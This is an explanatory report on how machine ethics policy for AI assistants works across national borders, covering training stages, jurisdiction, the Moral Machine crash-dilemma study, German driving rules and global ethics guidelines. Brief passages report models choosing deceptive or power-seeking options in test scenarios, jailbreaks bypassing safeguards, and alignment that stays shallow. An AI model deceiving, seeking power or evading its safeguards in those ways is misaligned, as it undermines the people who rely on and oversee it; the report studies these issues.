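# Machine ethics policy across borders: governing AI where values and laws differ

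## What machine ethics policy is and how it crosses borders

Machine ethics policy is the body of rules that governments, companies and international organisations write about which values an AI system must respect when its behaviour affects people. Some AI assistants now have hundreds of millions of users. A company trains such an assistant once, in one country, and people in a hundred other countries then ask it whether a grown daughter owes obedience to her father, whether scripture allows lending at interest, and which of two neighbouring states has the better claim to a province. Any response involves a choice about values, including a refusal to answer or an even-handed list of opinions, which a believer may find as offensive as a denial. Some of these countries have conflicting laws on what anyone may publish about such subjects, and no parliament or court has authority over all of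 them.

Language models' answers to questions about values reflect the country where the models were developed. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) put 281 statements from an online debating site to two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5), in English and in Chinese. The American models generally agreed that "Unpaid internships should be banned", while the Chinese models tended to disagree, which fits survey findings that people in China accept unequal power more readily than Americans do. Switching languages changed the pattern little. The direction of the gap is more certain than its size, because the main comparison used only statements on which the two groups of models had answered differently, and models from the same four families scored what each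 answer meant, with human checks on a sample. Newer models may also behave differently.

### Machine ethics, jurisdiction, hard and soft law

Machine ethics is the study and design of how machines should act when their actions affect people morally. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, by the philosopher James Moor, ranks machines by how fully they are ethical agents. The weakest kind is anything whose operation has moral consequences, even a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethics built into its design, like a cash machine that pays out the right sum and caps daily withdrawals. An explicit ethical agent would apply general principles to new situations and work out what to do when the principles conflict. A full ethical agent would also have consciousness and free will, as adult humans do. An AI assistant is hard to place on this scale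 because nobody programmed its answers one by one, and it can produce a moral argument on request, but that argument may have played no part in generating the answer.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Machine Ethics and AI Governance with Wendell Wallach* (2019), the ethicist Wendell Wallach distinguishes machines whose designers can foresee more or less every situation and fix the response in advance from machines that need some ethical procedure of their own. This is the important distinction for a regulator, who can write down what a cash machine must do but not what an assistant must reply to every question about marriage. Rules for the assistant therefore have to cover how the company builds and tests the system, or broad classes of answer.

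In law, jurisdiction is the authority of states to set and enforce rules (Ryngaert, *Jurisdiction*). The word also refers to the territory or legal system that holds this authority, such as Japan, California or the European Union. A state exercises extraterritorial jurisdiction when it makes, applies or enforces rules for people, property or events beyond its territory (Kamminga 2020, *Extraterritoriality*). A law's extraterritorial reach is its practical effect on people elsewhere.

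Hard law consists of rules that an authority can legally enforce, while soft law consists of recommendations, standards and pledges that it cannot. Wallach's examples of soft law include laboratory procedures, codes of conduct, technical standards and the conditions in insurance policies. Anyone can propose such a rule and drop it when the technology changes, which suits a fast-moving field, but competing versions multiply and breaches seldom bring a penalty. The distinction between hard and soft law is sometimes blurred, since a firm that ignores its insurer's conditions can lose its cover. In *AI, Governance and Ethics*, Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues describe Australia's eight AI ethics principles as entirely voluntary, so a company can disregard all of them without breaking the law. Critics call such principles "ethics washing" when they take the place of enforceable rules.

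### Where values enter an AI system

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the stages of developing an assistant as data acquisition, pretraining, finetuning, preference tuning and inference (when people use the model). A rule can apply at any of these stages, and its effect depends on the stage.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how much this text matters by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varying only what the text contained about AI. They gave the models thousands of scenarios about deception, power-seeking and similar behaviour, each with an acceptable and a harmful option. Models trained on ordinary text picked the harmful option 45% of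 the time. When invented documents about well-behaved AI systems made up about 1% of the text, the rate fell to 9%, and on questions that none of those documents covered, it fell from 40% to 6%. After identical further training, the two models' rates were 34% and 9% respectively when they were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. The scenarios concerned the conduct of AI systems, not marriage or blasphemy, so the results are indirect evidence about moral views in general, but they count against the idea that pretraining leaves a blank slate.

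The developer then finetunes the model by training it on example dialogues in which an assistant answers well. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) gives illustrative sizes of 0.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for this stage and 4 trillion for pretraining, about 6,700 times as many. Finetuning can still determine a model's political stance. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same base models on two popular sets of example answers and asked them about immigration, among other topics. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an earlier chatbot, a small Llama 3 model became much more likely to give neutral answers. On Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, it moved towards supporting immigration. The compilers of both sets wanted to improve how models follow instructions, not to shape views on immigration, so a rule covering only data that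 developers label as ethical would have missed both sets.

In preference tuning, people or other models choose the better of two answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the preferred answers. In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, preference tuning with the usual data changed the model's values very little, because the paired answers differed more in tone and length than in values. When the researchers built pairs that took opposite sides, the results depended on the tuning method. Direct preference optimisation, a common method, strongly amplified a stance the model already leaned towards, while proximal policy optimisation left the stance roughly where finetuning had put it. The choice of algorithm can therefore determine whose preferences the model reflects.

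Written instructions and filters come after training. A developer, or a business that builds on the model, can supply standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and separate filter programs can block a question or an answer. Both are easy to change and can differ from country to country, so they are well suited to localising a chatbot. They can also be bypassed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) conceded that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some "jailbreaks", or methods of getting round a model's restrictions.

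A rule on pretraining text has to bind the developer, usually in the developer's own country and before the product exists, while a rule on instructions or filters can bind whoever runs the service locally. A model's answers are the easiest thing for a foreign regulator to test. But *The Neutral Mask* (2026), which examines the model Llama 3.1, argues that later training provides only shallow alignment and leaves partisan structure intact inside the model. If so, a regulator that finds a sample of answers neutral can infer less from it about the model's other answers.

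### Three routes across a border

International law gives states more freedom to make rules for conduct abroad than to enforce them there. Ryngaert's *International jurisdiction law* explains that a state may legislate for events outside its territory when it has a recognised link to them, such as the nationality of the person who acts or a threat to its security. Its officials may generally enforce the law only at home. No recognised link formally takes precedence over the others, so two states can both have a good claim to regulate the same AI assistant.

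Many rules spread through trade. A country can make compliance a condition of selling there, as the European Union did with data protection, and a developer that prefers to maintain one product may then apply those rules everywhere. Values also spread from the seller's country to the buyer's, because an assistant built to suit the laws and customs of a company's home country still reflects them when it is sold abroad. Rules tied to trade are fairly simple to enforce because the importing country can fine the seller or close its market to them, though this threat is more effective when the market is large.

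A legislature can also write a law that covers acts abroad directly, often on the ground that their effects land at home. In an old example from competition law, importing countries pursued foreign cartels that raised prices for their consumers, while exporting countries sometimes tolerated the same cartels because they brought in money. Hong Kong's national security law of 2020 applies to offences that non-residents commit against Hong Kong from outside it, and Ryngaert notes that, read literally, it may cover foreigners who criticise Chinese policy from abroad. The EU's AI Act applies to some developers who have no establishment in the Union. Ryngaert points out that a person who publishes something online without aiming it at any particular country cannot know all the criminal laws in the world, and much the same difficulty arises with a chatbot. A law may also achieve nothing against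 a developer with no staff, assets or customers in the legislating state unless another government helps.

An AI developer's home state can decide which of its models foreigners may use. States widely accept one another's authority over their own nationals abroad, and governments use this authority to regulate the foreign activities of companies incorporated at home. They can also act on national security grounds. Fortune (2026) reported that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, presumably because it had no quick way to sort customers by nationality. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has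 taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) described the controls as the government's most significant step to date to restrict access to the most advanced models.

Anthropic said the government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, a flaw the company considered minor. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that the company promised to begin restoring access the next day. For eighteen days, the U.S. government had decided what people in every other country could use, and those countries' governments had no formal say. The order covered only access to the models, not what they told users about religion or family,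 but a home state that can withdraw a model altogether also has leverage over what it tells users.

### Who makes the rules

The bodies that write machine ethics policy differ greatly in what they can force anyone to do.

| Rule-maker | What it can compel | Example |
|---|---|---|
| States | Conduct on their own territory, through fines, bans and prosecution; abroad, mainly the conduct of their own citizens and companies | The US export directive of June 2026 |
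| Regional bodies | In the European Union, member states and companies that sell there; elsewhere, often nothing until each member legislates | The EU's AI Act |
| United Nations | A treaty binds the states that ratify it; recommendations and forums, such as the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, bind nobody | UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics |
| Standards bodies | Nothing directly; a standard gains force when a law, a contract or an insurer requires it | IEEE standards for autonomous systems |
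| Companies | Whatever their terms of service and default settings impose on users, in many countries at once | Anthropic's 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 |

Users encounter companies' rules before any others, although most accounts of international law put companies last. A company chooses its assistant's default behaviour, which is what the assistant does when neither the user nor a local operator has told it otherwise. That default applies wherever no law overrides it.

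### Disagreement about values, law and power

When governments fail to agree on a rule for AI, they may differ over values, legal technique, or who should have power. A remedy for one of these disagreements can be useless for another.

A disagreement about values would remain even if both governments had all the facts, identical legal systems and better-drafted policies. For example, one government might hold that an assistant should explain the case against a religion to anyone who asks, while another holds that doing so wrongs believers.

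People who want the same behaviour from a machine can still disagree about which legal methods to use. In 2019, Wallach said that Europeans were more willing to prohibit what they did not want through hard law, believing that developers would then invent acceptable alternatives, while Americans were reluctant to do so for fear of stifling innovation. The June 2026 dispute was somewhat similar, but within a single country. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected to the use of an order that gave no specific reasons. It wanted a statutory process with clear and open grounds.

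Rivalry concerns who gains, so a rough test for it is whether a government would still object if the same system, with the same answers, came from an ally. In 2020, Daly and colleagues asked whether the largest powers would end up setting the world's agenda on the principle that "might is right". In its 2017 AI plan, China aimed for world leadership in the technology and wrote of "taking the lead" in international standard-setting. In June 2020, Australia, the European Union, India, the United Kingdom, the United States and others formed the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence without China or Russia.

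Actual disputes usually mix several kinds of disagreement, and the parties have reasons to present one kind as another, since a moral objection sounds better than a commercial one. In 2018 the United States, Russia and other states blocked formal negotiations, under a UN convention, on governing or prohibiting fully autonomous weapons. A state could take that position because it sees nothing wrong with letting a machine decide to kill, and a negotiator would then need a moral argument or a national exemption to change its position. If the state doubts that a treaty could define the weapon, the negotiator would need a tighter definition. If it expects to be ahead in building such weapons, the negotiator would need a matching concession from its rivals.

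## How much moral views about machines differ between countries

Governments can disagree about machine ethics even when their citizens hold similar views, so citizens' views have to be measured separately. The largest attempt is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere opened in June 2016 to learn whom people want a self-driving car to save when it cannot save everyone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories. Such dilemmas are a small part of machine ethics, but no earlier study had asked people in so many places the same moral questions.

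### The crash dilemmas

In every dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes fail and somebody is certain to die. The visitor sees one picture of the car staying on course and one of it swerving, and clicks on the preferable outcome. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the car's passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Each group has one to five members drawn from twenty characters, including a baby in a pushchair, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

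Nine factors vary across the dilemmas. Six describe the potential victims: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or elderly, female or male, fit or large, and high or low social status. The other three describe the situation: whether the car has to swerve to save a group, whether the group are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. A session has 13 dilemmas, two for each of the six victim factors and one drawn entirely at random. The site also shuffles the three situational factors in every dilemma, which makes about 26 million combinations possible. Someone who spares a child crossing on a green light may care about the child's age or about the light, and only comparing many such combinations can separate the two.

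### Measuring a preference

The researchers expressed each preference as an average marginal component effect (AMCE). This is the change in the probability that people spare a group when one of its attributes changes, averaged over all the other attributes. For age, it is the probability of sparing a young group minus that of sparing an elderly one.

Suppose that visitors face 1,000 dilemmas (an invented figure), each setting a young group against an elderly one, and that only the crossing signals vary.

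| Crossing signals | Dilemmas | Choices sparing the young | Choices sparing the elderly | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 80% | 20% | +0.60 |
| Young on green, elderly on red | 200 | 90% | 10% | +0.80 |
| Young on red, elderly on green | 200 | 40% | 60% | −0.20 |

If each arrangement of signals counts equally, the AMCE for youth is (0.60 + 0.80 − 0.20) ÷ 3 = 0.40. Pooling all 1,000 choices would give 740 for the young and 260 for the elderly, a difference of 0.48. This is higher than 0.40 because dilemmas without signals are the most common. The real site also showed these dilemmas more often, so Awad and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for it.

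The invented visitors favour the young on average but save the elderly when the young are jaywalking, so they would not always want a car to save the young, even though the AMCE is 0.40. The AMCE also doesn't show how much visitors disagree with each other. A value of 0.40 means that 70% of the weighted choices went to the young, which could happen if every visitor chose the young 70% of the time, or if 70% of visitors always chose them and 30% never did.

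### Worldwide results

The three strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. The AMCE for youth was 0.49, which means that visitors spared the young in roughly three quarters of these dilemmas, since one group had to die. They also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, but less strongly, and they had a slight preference (0.06) for letting the car stay on course. Among individual characters, the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman ranked highest, and the criminal ranked just below the dog.

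Nearly half a million visitors also reported their age, education, gender, income, politics and religious views. None of these characteristics made much difference to the results, and none reversed a preference. Men and women both tended to spare women, for example, though women did so more strongly. Individuals still disagreed with each other, and about a quarter of the choices about age spared the elderly, but the six characteristics were poor predictors of who made which choice.

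### Three groups of countries

Awad and colleagues computed all nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They put the nine figures on a common scale and ran a clustering algorithm, which starts with each country as its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. The merges form a tree, which the researchers cut into three large branches.

The Western group contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern group includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern group consists of Latin America and some countries and territories with French influence, including France itself. The same groups appeared among visitors who relied on the pictures and did not open the written descriptions, so translation is unlikely to explain them. But the groups do not follow legal borders, since France and Germany are in different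 groups although the EU's AI Act applies in both.

The preferences for sparing the young and high-status people were much weaker in the Eastern group than elsewhere and strongest in the Southern group. Southern countries also had a much weaker preference for sparing humans over pets than the other groups did, and unusually strong preferences for sparing women and fit people. All three groups gave about the same weight to sparing pedestrians who cross legally.

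Most of these differences are in how strong a preference is, not in its direction. The comparison between groups uses scores relative to the average country, so a country can score far below average on sparing the young and still favour the young. One of the site's creators wrote in Behavioral Scientist's *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass* that people in most countries agreed on the general direction of the preferences, but their strength varied considerably.

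If two countries' views differed in direction, most people in one would support a rule that most people in the other oppose. A difference in strength matters mainly when two factors conflict, as when a car can save either one child or two elderly people. People who all prefer to save the young and to save the greater number can still disagree about that case, depending on which preference is stronger. Awad and colleagues found that both preferences were weaker in collectivist cultures than in individualistic ones, and thought this split might be an important obstacle to universal machine ethics. The obstacle may be smaller than it seems, because cultures that hold both preferences less strongly could often strike the same balance between them.

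Countries that are culturally closer to the United States, as measured by the World Values Survey, also tended to give answers closer to American ones. Across 72 countries, the rank correlation between cultural distance from the United States and difference from American answers was 0.49. This is substantial, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the countries' rankings.

Other national characteristics predicted the answers. People from countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, presumably because they see such rules broken more often. People from more unequal countries were more inclined to spare an executive over a homeless person. These are correlations, and the researchers did not try to establish causes.

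### The German ethics rules

Before the Moral Machine results came out, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had taken positions on several of the same questions. The country's transport minister appointed the commission, and a former constitutional judge chaired it. Its members included lawyers, philosophers, an auxiliary bishop, managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the head of a consumer federation. Its report contained twenty rules, which had no legal force of their own.

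Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property, in line with the answers on the Moral Machine. Rule 9 strictly prohibits distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Most visitors to the site wanted a car to favour a child over a pensioner, which Rule 9 would not allow.

The commission's Rule 9 allows that general programming of cars to reduce injuries may be justifiable, but it prohibits "offsetting" victims, or sacrificing one person to save several. The prohibition draws on a 2006 ruling of the Federal Constitutional Court on a law about hijacked aircraft. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because doing so treats them as mere instruments.

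To reconcile the two positions, the commission argued that nobody knows who the victims of a future crash will be when a manufacturer programs a car, so a car that minimises casualties can lower the risk to every road user equally. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest even though it will harm a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. Its members could not agree about cases where several people are already in immediate danger and the car can save only some of them.

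A rule that favours the young seems to fail this test, because it raises the risk to the elderly from the start. Its defenders could reply that everyone is young first, so everyone benefits from the rule before it puts them at greater risk. But people who are already old when the rule takes effect would face the greater risk without having had the benefit.

Parts of the commission's position have since become law. Germany's Act on Autonomous Driving took effect on 28 July 2021, according to the law firm Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving*. Under German law, autonomous vehicles may not prioritise one life over another on the basis of personal characteristics, according to the law firm CMS's guide *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*. According to the same guide, the law does not explicitly prohibit quantitative assessments, which leaves room for comparing the number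 of lives at stake.

### What public opinion can justify

Awad and colleagues wrote that officials who give children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash when a car first sacrifices a child in such a dilemma. But they did not argue that Germany should change its rules to match their results. The article in Behavioral Scientist went further, noting that the public can be ill-informed and biased, and calling the preference for high-status people troubling.

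Opinion data are good evidence of what people will accept, including which cars they will buy and which rules they will protest against. They can also help a government choose between ethically defensible options. The German commission left open whether cars should minimise casualties, so strong public support is a reasonable consideration on that question. But opinion data are weak grounds for removing a minority's protection. Bans on age discrimination exist partly to protect people from the majority's preferences. National averages also cannot show which country's average should apply when a French car drives through Germany.

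### Criticisms and replies

The participants chose to visit the site, so they were not a representative sample of any country. About 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. To test how much this mattered in the United States, Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match census data on age, gender, income and education. The five strongest effects kept their order and changed only slightly. The check covers only one of 130 countries, and it assumes that, say, older women who visited the site think like older women who did not. The researchers also pointed out that their groups of countries resemble cultural groupings established by other surveys, which would be unlikely if the data were mostly noise. Even so, they advised policymakers not to treat the results as definitive.

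Self-selection could especially distort comparisons between countries. Young, educated internet users may be more alike across countries than the general populations are, in which case the site's data would understate national differences. Some national figures also depend on very few answers. If a country had 101 visitors and each completed one session, they would have faced only 202 dilemmas designed to test the effect of age.

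Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose which group would die, and could not answer that the car should ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray tested whether this mattered in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), using samples of 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons that roughly matched the two populations. About half the participants had to choose between two groups, and their answers closely matched those from the Moral Machine. The others could also choose to treat the two groups equally. When the groups were men and women, 87.7% of people who had to choose saved the women, while 97.9% of those with the third option chose equal treatment.

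The psychologists ran two more studies. In one, with 843 Americans, the third option mentioned killing and said the car should decide without considering personal features. Between 84% and 93% still chose that option when the people differed in gender, fitness or status, though 53.1% wanted cars to favour people who obeyed the law. In the other, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred to allow a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, over one that also considered age, gender and status.

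In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected that two of the options in the first study used the word "kill" and the third did not, which made equal treatment sound kinder than it might be. A car that treats children and the elderly equally could be one that kills them indiscriminately. Changing the wording in the second study had already lowered support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. They added that a visitor who wanted the car to ignore age could have decided every dilemma on other grounds, and that if millions had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared.

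Other unpublished data came from sliders that users could adjust after their session, one for each factor, with the middle meaning no preference. Most of the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider still favoured humans, larger numbers, the young and people who cross legally. For gender and fitness, the middle was the most common position. Users also put the slider for social status in the middle, although their choices in the dilemmas had favoured people of high status.

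Both teams therefore found that most people, when given the option, want equal treatment regardless of gender, fitness and status, as the German rules require. Their findings differ on age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, while most slider users favoured the young. Either method could have influenced the answers, since each slider started at a position that the site had estimated from the user's own forced choices. Bigman and Gray surveyed only two Western countries, so their results cannot show whether an equality option would shrink the gap between countries such as Japan and Brazil.

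One objection to the scenarios used by Awad and colleagues is that cars seldom have to choose which of two groups of people will certainly die. Awad and colleagues replied that nobody knows how often such dilemmas occur, since drivers who die cannot report them and survivors may not have noticed them. They argued that society needs to agree on an answer beforehand, however rare the cases are. They conceded that their scenarios unrealistically assumed that the car knows exactly who everyone is and who will die.

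Manufacturers of self-driving cars cannot avoid questions about who should bear risk, as an example in the Behavioral Scientist article shows. When a car drives between a truck and a cyclist, every centimetre it moves to one side shifts some risk from one road user to another. Over millions of miles, cyclists might make up 80% of the deaths involving one model of car and passengers the other 20%, with the proportions reversed for another model. But the Moral Machine may not have measured people's views on these questions, because someone who would sacrifice one person to save two when the outcome is certain may think differently about small probabilities.

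### What people want from AI systems

The Moral Machine data end in December 2017, before AI assistants arrived. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 cover AI more broadly, but many measure how people feel about AI, not how they think it should behave. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, found excitement and nervousness almost equally common, often in the same people. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) used nationally representative surveys of 28,333 adults outside the United States, which included questions about whether they trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) drew on several such surveys and described Southeast Asians as the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it, with North Americans and Europeans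 more sceptical. Such trust affects whose rules people will accept, but it reveals little about which values those rules should contain.

In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked about values more directly, through a choice experiment with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. They used the choices to estimate how much weight people gave to 11 ethical principles in medical, financial and educational uses of AI. Overall, participants gave most weight to privacy, fairness and transparency, and little to sustainability and solidarity. The weights varied by country and by use, but about 200 people per country is too few to measure national differences precisely.

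Participants also fell into four groups by their pattern of choices. The largest group, 47% of participants, cared about only one of the principles, responsibility, and the researchers called this group "ethically disengaged". A government that wants its rules to reflect national values may therefore find that nearly half of the public has no strong view on most of the principles.

Other studies cover more countries but have few participants in each. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analysed how 1,500 people in 75 countries would instruct a language model to behave, in answers that averaged 40 words. That is an average of 20 people per country, all of them English-speaking crowdworkers. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* (2025) is based on seven rounds of questions to more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, or about 86 per country. Anthropic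 interviewed far more people, 80,508 in 159 countries and 70 languages, according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* (2026). But the interviews covered what people hoped for and feared from AI, not which values it should respect.

Lau and Nugroho (2026), of the polling company Gallup, wrote in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that no standardised global data on attitudes to AI existed yet. Gallup is asking about AI in more than 140 countries in its 2026 World Poll. One difficulty is that questions that are clear in countries where many people use AI can confuse people in countries where few do.

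### Variation within countries

A difference between two national averages can be real and still be a poor guide to individuals' values. Suppose, again with invented figures, that people's values run from 0 (traditional) to 1 (secular), and that the average is 0.45 in one country and 0.55 in another of the same size. If individuals typically differ from their own country's average by 0.2, only about 6% of the total variation lies between the two countries. If one person were picked at random from each country, the person from the more secular country would be the more secular of the two only about 64% of the time, assuming values in each country follow a bell curve.

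Research on AI assistants suggests a broadly similar picture. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant read 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and picked the best of four replies to each. For example, one reply to someone struggling with a loss might offer the comfort of faith, and another might offer secular reassurance. The researchers scored each person's choices on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from emphasizing security to emphasizing self-expression.

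In all five countries, most people's scores clustered around the middle, but a substantial share fell in each of the four corners, such as secular and security-minded or traditional and self-expressive. People also varied far more than the replies of the 21 language models the researchers tested. Some of the spread among people is probably noise, because only 70% of the requests concerned these two scales and each person's position on a scale depends on perhaps seven choices. Two people with identical views could easily get different scores.

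*Whose Norms?* (2026) asked participants in several countries, including Brazil and South Africa, to judge scenarios set in their own country and in others. Agreement, measured by how many participants chose the more popular answer, was lowest for scenarios set in their own country. This may be because people know about disputes at home but rely on a shared stereotype of life abroad. If so, officials who ask foreigners about a country's values will get a more uniform answer than its own citizens would give.

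Nationality is still informative about people's values. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared language models' answers with those of European Social Survey respondents. It found that how closely they matched varied more between countries, with Bulgaria and Sweden at the extremes, than between groups within any single demographic factor. This may be partly because comparing many countries leaves more room for extremes than comparing, say, men and women. Nationality could well be the most informative single fact about a person's values and still predict them poorly.

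## How shared principles become different rules

Organisations that publish ethics guidelines for AI use much the same words, however much people's values vary. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 such documents from governments, companies, charities and professional bodies. Of these, 73 called for transparency and 68 for justice or fairness, while 60 mentioned preventing harm, 60 responsibility and 47 privacy. No principle appeared in all 84. Laws based on these shared words still require different things of the same machine. In 2026 the US Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado over what fairness requires of AI.

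### Counting principles

No database of AI ethics guidelines existed when Jobin and colleagues began, so they combined several searches. Four web pages that collected links yielded 27 documents, Google searches for phrases such as "AI principles" yielded 28, and the references in those documents led to 17 more. They found another 12 before the search ended in April 2019, for a total of 84, including Germany's twenty rules for self-driving cars. They tagged every relevant passage and sorted the 1,180 tags about ethical principles into eleven groups.

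Some of the agreement comes from how the principles were grouped. The group for justice and fairness includes unbiased data, diversity, equal access to AI and the right to challenge a decision. A company that promises to check its data for bias and a government that promises citizens an appeal therefore both count as supporters of fairness, though they have promised different things. Jobin and colleagues concluded that the documents diverged on what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they concern and how to carry them out. Private companies, for instance, wrote about discrimination much less often than about fairness or bias.

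The collection also left out much of the world. Twenty of its documents came from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom, but none came from an African or South American country or a Chinese issuer. The researchers included only documents in English, French, German, Greek or Italian, which ruled out any guideline available only in Chinese.

*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) more than doubled the sample, to 200 documents from 37 countries, and added Portuguese and Spanish. It found 17 groups of principles, and the most common were much the same as before, with reliability and safety joining them at 78%. The gaps were also similar, with 58 documents from the United States, 11 from China, one from India and one from all of Africa. China published more AI research papers than the United States in 2019, so its low count probably reflects the search more than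 Chinese interest in the subject. African governments had also passed data protection laws, which a search for "guidelines" would miss. Corrêa and colleagues cite a review that found such laws in 17 of the African Union's 55 member states.

The most common principle was transparency in government documents (89.5%), reliability in company documents (87.5%) and fairness in campaigning groups' documents (88.2%). Companies may favour reliability because they can usually show that a product is reliable without giving up any control over it.

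*Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (Younas, 2025) examines a database of over 100 sets of AI principles, from places as different as the European Union, Japan and China, and argues that they converge although the reasons behind them differ. A supporter of fairness may start from equal rights, Confucian social harmony or divine justice in Islamic law. Younas thinks it matters more that they all recognise fairness as a question to work on together than that they frame it the same way. This shared recognition is useful, since governments can hardly negotiate about a subject that some of them refuse to discuss. But governments that agree to discuss fairness can still be far from agreeing on a rule, and Younas's evidence is his own reading of the database's keywords.

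Some of the agreement may also come from borrowing. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics*, a review of Chinese academic writing, found 110 publications that referred to existing guidelines. More than half of these referred to European guidelines, and only 26% to guidelines from the Chinese government. If Chinese and European authors have read the same guidelines, their use of the same words is weak evidence that they reached the same view independently.

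### From a word to a technical requirement

A principle usually goes through four steps before it changes what a machine does. Someone chooses a word, defines it, writes a test based on the definition that a court or regulator can apply, and turns that test into something engineers can build or measure. Countries can diverge at each step, as they do on transparency.

AI ethics documents from different regions differ least in which principles they name. Transparency was the most common principle in the count by Jobin and colleagues, and regional differences in the larger survey were mostly in how the principles ranked. In Asian documents, for example, doing good and avoiding harm ranked in the top five, while accountability did not.

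The definitions differ more. The documents that Jobin and colleagues read variously called for developers to disclose their source code, their use of data, the limits of their systems or the money they had invested. Data protection offices and non-profit groups tended to propose audits, while companies proposed technical solutions. Definitions of privacy differ even more, in an example that Corrêa and colleagues take from an earlier review. A Chinese white paper on AI standards accepted that AI could gather more information than people had consented to, apparently without treating this as a breach of privacy. An Indian government paper proposed a public education campaign to make people's consent meaningful.

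A legal test must specify who owes what to whom and what counts as a breach. Many countries have not yet settled these points. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries on developments up to September 2025. Of these, 58% had some framework on transparency, but only 18% required the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems. In many countries, then, a bank may have to explain its decisions while a welfare office using similar software does not. Corrêa and colleagues found that 98% of the documents they reviewed were soft law.

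Richer countries are more likely to make their rules binding. When a country had a framework on one of the topics in the index, it was binding in 58% of cases in developed economies and 22% in developing ones. In a foreword to the index, Vilas Dhar, who heads a foundation that funds work on AI, attributes the gap to bargaining power, not a lack of legal skill in poorer countries. Their governments depend on foreign AI systems that they cannot yet replace, so they have little leverage over the suppliers. Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases, counting both binding and non-binding frameworks.

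The last step, building a system that complies, leaves room for disagreement even between countries with identically worded laws. An engineer could satisfy a duty to explain decisions by publishing the model's code, by keeping a log for auditors, or by giving each rejected applicant a short list of reasons. These methods are not interchangeable. A rejected applicant would learn almost nothing from the code of a large neural network, and a list of reasons would do little to help an auditor find a pattern across thousands of decisions.

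### What fourteen experts meant by the words

In *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) argue that the central challenge in AI ethics is translating shared values between contexts, rather than defining them. They interviewed 14 people in 10 countries for 45 to 60 minutes each. All the participants worked on AI and knew a particular culture well. The interviewers asked them to define five values "based on your cultural context": bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy.

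Several participants described privacy as something a family or community holds jointly. One contrasted Western concern for the individual with Māori extended families, who "talk about us, rather than I". Another remark was that privacy laws recognise only the individual. The difference would matter for genetic data, for example. If a woman agrees to share hers, she satisfies a law based on individual consent, but she also reveals facts about her brothers, who might have a say under a collective rule.

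To these participants, transparency meant being able to question a system and hold someone responsible for it. One described farmers who asked how an AI tool knew whether it would rain. Nobody could explain, and the farmers became uncomfortable sharing their data. Technical documentation would have met many official definitions of transparency without reassuring the farmers.

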